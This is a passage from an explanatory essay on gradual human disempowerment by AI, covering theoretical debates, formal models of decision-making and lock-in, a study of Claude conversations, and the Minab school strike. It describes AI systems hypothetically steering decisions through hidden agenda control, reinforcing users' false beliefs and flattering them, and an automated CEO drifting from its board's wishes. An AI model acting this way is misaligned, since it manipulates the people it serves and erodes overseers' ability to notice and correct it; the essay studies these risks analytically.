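Roger argues that under these conditions, shareholders would know what their AI systems were doing and could redirect them, and politicians would notice terrible results and could campaign against them. If most people lost out anyway, shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians would have gained. Roger therefore asked for one simple story in which every step is plausible and none of these people ends up with the power. The story would end with AI systems spreading through space in pursuit of values that no human endorses, while the remaining people slowly starved.

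Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's authors, replied that the argument doesn't depend on any of the three conditions failing completely. A company can do great harm through ruthless optimisation and true but misleading statements. The prospect of a war can create dangerous pressure even if no war comes. Douglas expects the condition on rights to weaken first, because competition will give AI systems decision-making power whatever their legal status. He also doubts that owners are as well informed as Roger assumes. Douglas has little idea what the companies he holds shares in are doing, and thinks many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their own companies. An executive who notices a harmful practice can shut down a department, but can't end a practice that the whole industry needs to stay competitive.

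Roger answered that shareholders don't need to follow every decision. They know little about companies today, yet the companies still pay them, and people are happy to buy shares. This is a strong reply to Douglas's point about ignorance but a weaker one on control, since someone can receive dividends for life without influencing anything. Part of the disagreement is about whether rich owners who no longer influence decisions still have power. If their income is secure, their situation is a kind of relative disempowerment, and Roger's question about who starves, and why, is still unanswered.

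A legal proposal shows how people could own companies without controlling them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that the law create "algorithmic corporations", which identifiable people would own and AI systems would run, so that someone is answerable for what AI agents do. Each owner would give a digital key to an AI manager, which could then sign contracts and delegate to other AI systems. Arbel and colleagues expect these companies' goals to generally match those of their AI managers. The proposal would satisfy Roger's condition that people own the profits, but the owners' control would depend on whether they could judge the manager's work and dismiss the manager.

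In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson reached a conclusion similar to Roger's. He said he knew of no scenario in which all humans lose power without misaligned AI that was as plausible as an AI-enabled coup or power-seeking AI. A coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that a risk can deserve attention even if it is less likely than those two, and Davidson qualified his claim.

In the same debate, one author pointed out that most Americans and Canadians could not legally buy shares in the leading private AI companies. A critic replied that such restrictions apply to AI systems at least as strictly as to people, so they would concentrate wealth among the investors who are legally allowed to buy. The reply seems right, and it makes the example evidence for Roger's view.

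Several other replies come closer to the story Roger wanted. In one, a powerful person agrees to let an AI take over their estate after a century of wealth and influence that the AI provides. Each such bargain puts pressure on rivals to accept one too. This explains why elites might knowingly give up control, but it relies on misalignment because the AI must want something for itself. An analogy in a comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* has the same limitation. Monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city, and some of them have human representatives who sincerely defend their interests. The monkeys still lose the forest because other people and organisations in the city care only about their own growth and security.

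Kulveit's own answer depends on whom a government's AI obeys. If it obeys the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would resist. If it serves the state as an institution, politicians may end up approving whatever it proposes. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, although he has almost no say in taxation or government spending. Davidson asked why politicians wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people.

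Rivalry between states offers a possible answer to Davidson. Two powers might each put a growing share of output into AI-run defence because the other does. Owners wouldn't keep the gains, because governments would tax them to pay for the defence. Britain did something similar in the Second World War, when it spent about half its national income on the war and its top rate of income tax reached 97.5%. Neither leader would gain much, and neither could stop alone. This could happen without any fighting and without any AI disobeying anyone. But two leaders who could end the race by agreement haven't completely lost control, and they would have a strong reason to agree long before their own people starved.

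Existing accounts therefore only partly meet Roger's request. Some plausibly describe owners and politicians who stop steering, but those in which nobody keeps the gains depend on misaligned AI or on leaders who fail to make a bargain that would save them all. Until someone offers a plausible account that needs neither condition, power concentration is better supported than loss of control by everyone.

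## Whether people would notice and resist

Voters who saw their influence shrinking could elect governments that limited AI, and workers could strike while employers still needed them. Anyone defending premise 4 therefore has to explain why people wouldn't stop the change in time. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would also weaken people's ability to notice and object. People can resist a loss only if they know about it, and they can lose a lot of influence while keeping their votes and job titles.

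### How a committee can lose control

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. They look at "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a decision whatever everyone else wants. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members are decisive, which gives ten smallest decisive coalitions. AI can reduce people's control over such a committee in three ways:

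- **People drop out of decisions.** If software takes over so much of the work that the committee shrinks from five people to three, two people can decide where three used to have to agree.
- **AI systems join the group.** If they take two of the five seats, only one of the ten smallest coalitions consists entirely of people. If they take three, the two remaining people can't decide anything without an AI's vote, while the AI systems can decide everything without them.
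- **AI chooses the options.** Boudreaux's "agenda control" works even if every voter is human.

Agenda control can be powerful. Suppose three councillors have to choose what to build on a vacant site. One prefers a park, then a library, then a car park. Another prefers the library, then the car park, then the park. The third prefers the car park, then the park, then the library. If their AI assistant leaves out the car park, the park wins by two votes to one. If it leaves out the park, the library wins, and if it leaves out the library, the car park wins. The assistant has no vote but can produce any of the three results, and the councillors would see nothing odd in the count.

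Human clerks and party leaders can already keep options off the agenda, but their power is limited because other people can suggest what is missing, as residents who want a car park surely would. An AI's control of the agenda would be much harder to detect if residents and journalists relied on the same system as the councillors. Policy myopia, the neglect of slow and hidden risks, would also make that control easier to miss.

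Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the number of decisive coalitions, the size of the smallest ones and who belongs to them. In their model, the end state is a single smallest coalition that is decisive for every choice. The model can be used to measure how close a society is to that state, but not to predict when it will get there. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux describes the tipping point less formally, as the stage when AI has shaped all the options that people see.

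The formal condition isn't enough to identify a loss of human control. A jury that must be unanimous and a dictatorship both have just one decisive coalition, made up of all twelve jurors in the first case and only the dictator in the second, so it is essential to check who is in the coalition. Moon and Boudreaux recommend a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for fields such as defence and democratic government. That rule would keep people in the coalitions, but a committee of five people would comply with it even if they always chose from an AI's shortlist.

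### Ideas that don't need people

People also get their sense of what is normal, and what is worth fighting, from the culture around them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful ideas used to be limited because they needed people to spread them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand American members in the mid-19th century and have only a handful today. AI systems can write, translate and promote ideas, and can increasingly pass them to one another, so an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who believed it.

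Suppose a movement treats its members so badly that half leave each year, and every ten members recruit three new ones a year. The movement shrinks until it disappears. If AI-run accounts recruit another 100 people a year, the movement instead settles at 500 members, with 250 leaving each year and 250 joining (150 recruited by members and 100 by AI). It can then survive without treating its members any better.

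The old limit was never very strong, since ideologies that sent millions of their followers to die in wars still spread by winning converts faster than they lost them. AI can also help people give up false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a version of GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. But the researchers had told the model to argue against the theory, and a company that wants satisfied customers may end up with a model that is more inclined to agree with them.

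### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The largest study of this problem, *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study counts people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. Researchers usually can't tell from a chat what someone values or does afterwards. They therefore mostly measured the potential for each problem:

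- Reality distortion, where Claude might give a user false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is persecuting them.
- Value judgement distortion, where a user leaves it to Claude to decide what is right or who is a bad person.
- Action distortion, where a user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude wrote.

An AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

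| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe potential for reality distortion was rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. The ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose test on a four-level scale.

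The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about 1 in 5,600, they had acted against their values, and some regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people don't always go back and tell a chatbot that its advice went badly.

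The researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially from around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. But different people may have started to leave ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Users may also have complained less about simple mistakes as Claude improved, which would make conversations with potential for disempowerment a larger share of those rated.

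Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs up than average. When they had acted on Claude's advice and seemed to regret it, their ratings fell below average. But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations highly. This is the study's most worrying result for premise 4, because a company that relied on ratings would learn little about the problem from the users its product had misled most.

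The study also tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score answers during training. On 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers, choosing the answers this model scored highest did not much change how common such answers were. Ordinary training may therefore not remove the problem, though it doesn't seem to make it much worse.

Chat logs can't show whether institutions are slipping out of human control. The study looked at single conversations and couldn't follow users between them. If a minister asked Claude about every decision for a year, the study would count each harmless-looking chat separately and miss the pattern. The sample also excluded business systems, where AI agents may make decisions without any conversation. And people who have accurate beliefs and act on their own values could still have no influence over their government. The study is good evidence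 that some people willingly let AI judge for them, but only weak evidence about what would happen to institutions such as parliaments.

### The school in Minab

Military targeting is a harder test of human oversight because people must approve decisions quickly and mistakes can kill people. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

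US forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, ranks possible targets and recommends weapons. With its help, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many people work in parallel and planners can prepare targets in advance, so this rate doesn't show how long an officer had to consider the school. But Palantir's chief technology officer has said the system allowed more than twice as many strikes a day with far fewer human analysts, according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*.

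The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as military, according to Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon investigation, as summarised in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. In the same account, an analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. CNN's sources said personnel had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence, even though the targeting platform displayed alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

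Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. The company also says that responsibility for strikes always lies with the military. Former officials who spoke to Semafor agreed that people were to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones.

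Accounts of Claude's role also conflict. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets.

Investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April. According to Egypt Independent, an official told reporters that the process had since been delayed because the failures went back years and further examination was needed. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that a final accounting of what had happened was still missing, and Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. In March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked whether AI identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human checked it. The published accounts don't settle either question.

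An out-of-date database limits what an approving officer sees, much as agenda control does. But people made the original mistake, and if CNN's sources are right, the software displayed a warning that could have prevented the strike. The case is therefore better evidence that speed weakens human approval than that AI can steer the people who give it. People did notice the harm. Within weeks, Amnesty International had used satellite images to trace the school's separation from the base, and Reuters had found the school's website. Yet nine months later, the Pentagon still hadn't given a public explanation.

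### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička thinks theories of gradual disempowerment treat people too much like spectators and lean towards technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through.

Jedlička argues that these theories overlook how people respond to what they believe about AI, as well as to its actual effects. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even if bad management was the real cause. Predictions of disempowerment could therefore help prevent it, if people came to fear very powerful AI enough to redirect its development before anyone builds it. Jedlička calls this redirection a "social singularity".

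Jedlička also expects organised conflict. The people AI threatens now include skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and incomes depend on the industry, might oppose them. Personal relationships with AI could add to both camps, because some people will grow attached to AI companions while others will resent being watched or told what to do.

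Jedlička doubts that the change would be as uniform across the world as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. The EU has stronger employment protection and stricter AI laws than the US, which may help it cope with the disruption. China's government can control both how companies use AI and what the public hears about it. Early choices may keep countries on different paths.

A small calculation shows how much depends on resistance. Suppose AI takes away 4 points of people's influence each year, out of 100, and people win back a fraction r of everything they have lost so far. The loss stops growing when the two are equal:

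total loss = 4 ÷ r

If people win back 20% of what they have lost each year, they end up 20 points down, which is unpleasant but far from a catastrophe. If AI makes the harm harder to notice and halves this recovery rate, r, to 10%, they end up 40 points down. At 4%, they lose everything. Jedlička is right that a theory without r will predict disaster whatever people do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that r would fall, but nobody knows how far.

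Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong resistance would be either, and accepts that resistance could backfire. Governments might suppress a revolt and entrench the existing order for decades. Society might also drift for years, much as the gradual theories predict, until unrest suddenly breaks out. Differences between countries are reassuring only if the countries that keep people in charge can withstand competition from those that don't.

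Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. The Luddites lost after Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and the government sent around 12,000 soldiers against them. Jedlička says that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, but the Swing riots had a more lasting effect than this suggests. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the riots he cites, concluded that threshing machines didn't return on the old scale. Poor and badly organised workers therefore delayed a technology that many farmers wanted.

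### Opposition so far

Many people already worry about where AI is heading. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Pew's survey of 25 countries that year supports Jedlička's point about national differences, since only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. But people can support rules in a survey without giving anything up, and a voter who wants such rules may still choose a candidate for other reasons.

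Some opponents have gone further. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes and attempts to poison AI models' training data, neither of which has stopped development. Lawsuits have cost the companies more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated copies of their books. But the judge had ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was legal, so the case made copying more expensive without protecting writers from competition. The state attorneys general's suits against OpenAI wouldn't protect jobs either.

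Local campaigns against data centres come closer to the braking force that Jedlička describes, because AI companies can't expand without computing power. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these campaigns, estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025, with most of that total delayed rather than blocked. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against bringing a large data centre project into the city, after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. The developer continued the project without the city and changed the design to use less water.

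These campaigners noticed a harm and acted on it, but a data centre is an unusually easy target. It needs a site and permits, and its neighbours can see it and may worry about their electricity bills. A ministry can start following an AI's advice without applying for a permit that people could oppose. Still, campaigns against data centres can slow disempowerment even when they have other aims, because scarcer computing makes it more expensive to replace people.

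Workers have won the most direct limits on AI by striking. Hollywood's writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023. Their new contract barred studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it, but allowed writers to use it with the studio's consent. Dockworkers on the US East Coast went on strike for three days in 2024, and their next contract kept a ban on fully automated terminals. Both groups won because their employers couldn't yet do the work without them. A union that waits until AI can write the scripts or run the port will have much less bargaining power.

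## When a change becomes hard to reverse

A port owner who replaces dockworkers with machines and later regrets it can hire people again. This might take years and a lot of money, but the owner can decide to do it alone. Going back is harder if shipping lines have built their timetables around machines that work all night. A port that returned to human crews would then lose customers to its rivals, so all the ports would have to switch back together. And if nobody remembered how to run a port without machines, and AI also ran the ministries that might order a change, the switch to machines might be impossible to reverse.

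Lock-in therefore comes in degrees: a change can be costly to reverse, reversible only by joint action, or practically permanent. Premise 4 requires at least the second degree, where most companies or countries would like to go back but each would lose by going first. Cost alone isn't enough, because almost every large investment is costly to undo and people undo some of them anyway. Kulveit and colleagues also claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which holds only if the change is practically permanent.

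*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points to three things that can keep delegation to AI reversible: people's effective right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Someone concerned with the very long term may set a higher bar for permanence. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, for example, looks for effects that could easily not have happened and that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. A century of rule by AI would probably fail that test, even though it would be effectively permanent for the people living under it.

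### How a small lead can settle the outcome

An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events and not just on what people want or what works best. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can happen with a simple model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two technologies compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the users naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other, but each technology improves as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience.

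Suppose that the two technologies are a human-run and an AI-run advice service. Some users value the human-run service 5 points above the AI-run one, and each extra user by which the AI service leads adds 0.1 to its value. These users prefer the AI service once

0.1 × lead > 5, so lead > 50

Until then, the lead goes up and down at random. After it passes 50, every new user chooses the AI service, so the lead can only grow. If the human-run service had got far enough ahead first, it would have taken the whole market in the same way.

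When the two groups are the same size and have equally strong preferences, each service is equally likely to win. But if 51% of arriving users naturally prefer the AI service, it wins about 88% of the time.

Timing also matters in this model. An early subsidy worth 2 points to each user of the human-run service would raise the switching point from a lead of 50 to 70. Once the AI service leads by 200, even people who naturally prefer the human-run service get 15 points more from the AI service (0.1 × 200 − 5), so the same subsidy would change nobody's choice. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that expectations can make lock-in more likely, since people may join the service they expect to win.

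But some technologies get more expensive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, costs more once the best dam sites are taken. In Arthur's model, competing technologies then share the market. They can also share it if the benefits of extra users level off. A human-run service could therefore survive if computing became scarce, or if an AI service with a billion users improved little by adding another million.

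### The dispute over the keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes arranged in 1873 to stop typewriter bars from jamming. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) argued that typists were stuck with it even though August Dvorak had designed a much better layout in the 1930s. Few people learned Dvorak's layout because few machines had it, which gave manufacturers little reason to build more.

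Ten years later, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, objected that economists were treating different claims as the same. An early choice may do no harm, or it may turn out badly for reasons that nobody could have known. A market outcome is an avoidable mistake only if people could have done better with what they knew, or could do better now. In 1990, they had already challenged the evidence for Dvorak's layout, pointing out that Dvorak may have been involved in the US Navy trial that favoured it, and that a government trial in 1956 found no benefit from retraining typists. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, found that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient adaptations to the conditions in which they arose.

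The critics seem to have the stronger argument about keyboards. They argue more generally that the owner of a better technology can profit from overcoming a rival's lead. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is better for the first users, but B is better if enough people adopt it. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that with 100 expected users, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 to attract them, while A's owner could spend only 1,450.

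This is less reassuring when the choice is between AI and people. AI companies own their models and can sell them at a loss to win early users, but nobody owns the practice of having people make decisions. A government could pay to keep that practice going, but it would need to do so for benefits that individual users don't notice, such as having officials who can refuse an order.

### What makes it hard to go back

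People lose skills slowly and may take even longer to rebuild them. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes how a company could lose skills without anyone intending it. AI produces work that looks finished, so managers conclude they need fewer skilled people and stop hiring juniors. The company keeps up its output but accumulates "capability debt", because fewer people are learning to check the work or handle unfamiliar problems.

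Rohde draws mainly on research about software and doesn't measure how much skill companies have lost. Some of this research is also out of date. In a 2025 METR trial, for example, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, but today's agents can do much more on their own. Better AI makes a breakdown less likely, but it doesn't preserve a company's ability to go back to human engineers. If AI can do everything its engineers did, the company has even less reason to train new ones.

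As a rough example, suppose a profession stops training newcomers, careers last 40 years and its members are spread evenly by age. Half of them remain after 20 years, an eighth remain after 35, and nobody is left to teach after 40. If each expert can train one person every five years, the profession needs at least 5 years to return to its original size if training restarts after 20 years, and at least 15 if it restarts after 35.

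Institutions can restore a skill if some people have kept it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary. The academy resumed teaching it in 2015 because of worries about attacks on satellites and computers. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it.

Procedures can disappear as well as skills. A benefits office that wanted to replace its AI with people would need trained staff, forms people can fill in, files people can read, rules short enough to learn, and offices where claimants can appeal. Keeping all this in reserve looks wasteful as long as the AI works. Sweden has had to preserve one older system by law, requiring its largest banks since 2021 to provide cash services even though most Swedes now rarely pay in cash.

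Money already spent on equipment can also make a change hard to reverse. Suppose that AI handles a case for 30, with 20 going to build the data centre and 10 to run it, while a person does the same work for 25. Before anyone builds the data centre, the person is cheaper. Afterwards, the 20 is already spent, so switching to the person would mean paying 25 to save 10. Liebowitz and Margolis note that it can make sense for a company to keep using an inferior technology for this reason. But the reason lasts only as long as the equipment does, and AI chips need replacing after several years, so their owners have regular chances to change course.

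Debt could make governments more reluctant to limit AI. Technology companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres. If banks and pension funds hold much of this debt, a law that sharply reduced the use of AI would also hurt savers.

Herrera describes a loop in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes AI more capable, and the hope of higher productivity attracts more finance. Disappointing profits could break this loop, so heavy borrowing doesn't guarantee that the expansion will continue. But the infrastructure that companies have already built might stay in use. Many investors in British railways lost money after the boom of the 1840s, but the railways continued to operate.

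Dependence on a few suppliers makes an AI system even harder to leave. Herrera says a system becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it and can't replace it without serious disruption. Munich's city government had moved about 15,000 computers from Microsoft Windows to the free system Linux by 2013, but voted in 2017 to go back, partly because of compatibility problems. Competition between AI suppliers would make it easier to switch from one to another, but would do little to help a city return to human staff, because every supplier would be selling AI.

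The law can require people to use a technology. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most other tugs didn't have them either. A court might one day find a doctor negligent for failing to consult an AI. Or a legislature might promise every applicant for a building permit an answer within an hour, which no human office could provide. Such laws are probably the easiest of these obstacles to remove, since a legislature that can still act independently can repeal them for everyone at once.

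### Beliefs that reinforce themselves

People won't try to reverse a change they believe is good or inevitable. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI could entrench beliefs. Developers train language models on what people write and prefer. Users then pick up these opinions from the models, and their later messages help to train new models. Users who treat the AI as an independent source count the same evidence twice, because its answers partly repeat their own opinions.

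In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes new, imperfect measurements in every round, tells the AI their current estimate and hears the AI's combined estimate. The group becomes certain of a false answer if

number of people × AI's trust in people × people's trust in AI > 1

A trust of 1 means giving someone else's estimate as much weight as they claim it deserves, and a trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. With 100 people, the threshold is reached when both kinds of trust are 0.1. Below the threshold, the group eventually finds the right answer, but above it, early errors are passed back and forth and gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them.

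The formula seems to make lock-in almost certain with millions of users. Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to trust each opinion less as the group grows, so a poll of 5 million strangers may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

In a follow-up simulation, a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority had no information beyond the group's beliefs, but the simulated people treated it as an expert. On all four topics, opinions moved close to one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but the setup made lock-in more likely because the simulated people never encountered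 new evidence.

The most realistic test used 837,989 real conversations that people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, it also turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. When they followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other influences, all six measures suggested that variety fell after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

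Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't sure what caused the drops. Less variety also isn't the same as lock-in. People may raise fewer moral topics with a chatbot because they have started using it for work, even if their views haven't changed.

### How long could it last?

The best-known argument that institutions could become practically permanent is in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Human institutions change partly because their leaders die, their successors want different things, and each generation reinterprets the founding texts. An institution run by advanced AI could avoid all of this. It could store an exact record of its goals, keep copies in many places, and use the copies to correct any system that drifted from those goals. If it also had overwhelming economic and military power, no outsider could overthrow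 it. *AGI and Lock-In* concludes that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

They argue that this would be technically possible, not that it is likely. They also assume that AI can be aligned, since an institution can't preserve its goals if its AI doesn't reliably pursue them. Their argument therefore applies better to a dictator who took power in an AI-enabled coup than to premise 5, under which the change locks in before anyone has solved alignment. The goals of institutions run by poorly aligned AI might keep changing, but people could still lose control for good.

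A change could also become irreversible if society grew too fragile to recover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden disaster caused by superintelligent AI with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until one more shock makes it collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, fake news has destroyed trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of jobs, and governments watch everyone. AI-driven cyberattacks then cut off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too distracted and distrustful to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

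Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that may go on growing without people. The scenario adds the idea of a threshold to premise 4. In the earlier calculation, people who win back 10% of their lost influence each year end up 40 points down, and they can still recover if AI's advance stops. But if society breaks down at a loss of 30 points, they never get the chance to recover. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate where any threshold lies, leaving that to later research.

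She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the world is now far more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and grew by about 6% in 2021, partly because the same connections helped scientists develop vaccines and companies distribute them.

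### Changes that people reversed

Arthur's simplest example of lock-in is an island where drivers can choose either side of the road. Once most of them drive on the left, a small reward won't persuade any one driver to switch to the right. Sweden was in this position until 1967. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters voted to keep driving on the left, but parliament decided in 1963 to change, mainly because neighbouring countries drove on the right. After four years of preparation, the whole country switched early one Sunday morning.

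Companies have sometimes managed such a change by agreement. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.Net, explains that railways rarely change the distance between their rails unless neighbouring lines do the same. In 1886 the railways of the American South agreed to make the change together, and over two days their workers shifted one rail by three inches along more than 11,000 miles of track. It helped that every company gained from being able to exchange trains with the North.

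A better product can also overtake a leader without buyers coordinating. Sony's Betamax video recorder had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before its rival VHS arrived in 1977. Within months VHS was selling more, because its tapes could record for four hours instead of two. Buyers could easily see the advantage, and most households didn't own a recorder yet. After decades of rule by AI, people couldn't easily see the advantage of returning to human officials, and they would already be living under the AI system.

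A change is harder to reverse when powerful people profit from it. Britain's Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, after decades of campaigning and a large revolt by enslaved people in Jamaica. It paid the slave owners £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. Buying out the owners of AI companies might be much more expensive, and a government that relied on taxes from those companies would also have to give up that revenue.

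Dutch voting is probably the closest precedent for taking a public function back from machines. By 2006 most voters in the Netherlands used electronic voting machines. That October, campaigners showed on television that they could tamper with a common model. The government withdrew approval for the machines the following year, and voters went back to paper ballots. Germany's constitutional court went further in 2009, ruling that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge.

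The Dutch government that gave up voting machines had come to power in an election that relied heavily on them. It could still reverse course because the machines only recorded and counted votes, officials remembered how to do this on paper, and the campaigners had found the fault themselves. A ministry might one day use the same AI system to pay benefits, check the payments for errors and advise on whether to replace the system. To show that anything was wrong, outsiders would then need their own access to the records and enough skill to understand them.

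## Whether aligned AI would prevent the problem

If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, a minister could ask one how to keep people in charge of the ministry and get an honest answer. Several AI safety researchers think such systems would stop humanity as a whole from losing control. On this view, gradual disempowerment is a by-product of failed technical alignment. Solving alignment would then largely solve disempowerment too, so it matters much less which problem comes first.

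### Where would an aligned company go wrong?

In Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, automated companies trade with one another until they have used up what people need to live. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, asked in the 2021 discussion of the piece why the companies would do this if each served its shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, join the same trade network and reinvest most of its profits, but if its shareholders were short of food or clean air, it would use its resources to provide them. Competition explains why companies produce and save so much, but not why their owners never receive the proceeds.

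Critch replied with a story about a board and its automated chief executive. At first the board meets regularly with the AI to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes all the others would stop, but they never reach a deal.

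Christiano considered this AI plainly misaligned, since alignment research is meant to prevent an AI from keeping a board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants. Another participant suggested that the disagreement depended on how much work it would take to correct the AI. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, the AI would be only slightly misaligned and competition would cause most of the harm. If correcting the AI took nearly as much work as training it, the main failure would be technical.

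They also disagreed about why companies that care only about production would win. Critch suggested that such companies would cooperate with one another better than countries do. Christiano replied that an American manufacturer that shared its methods freely with Chinese rivals would lose to one that charged for them, and that charging would also benefit the US. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less. That is possible, but companies that served their shareholders could make the same deal.

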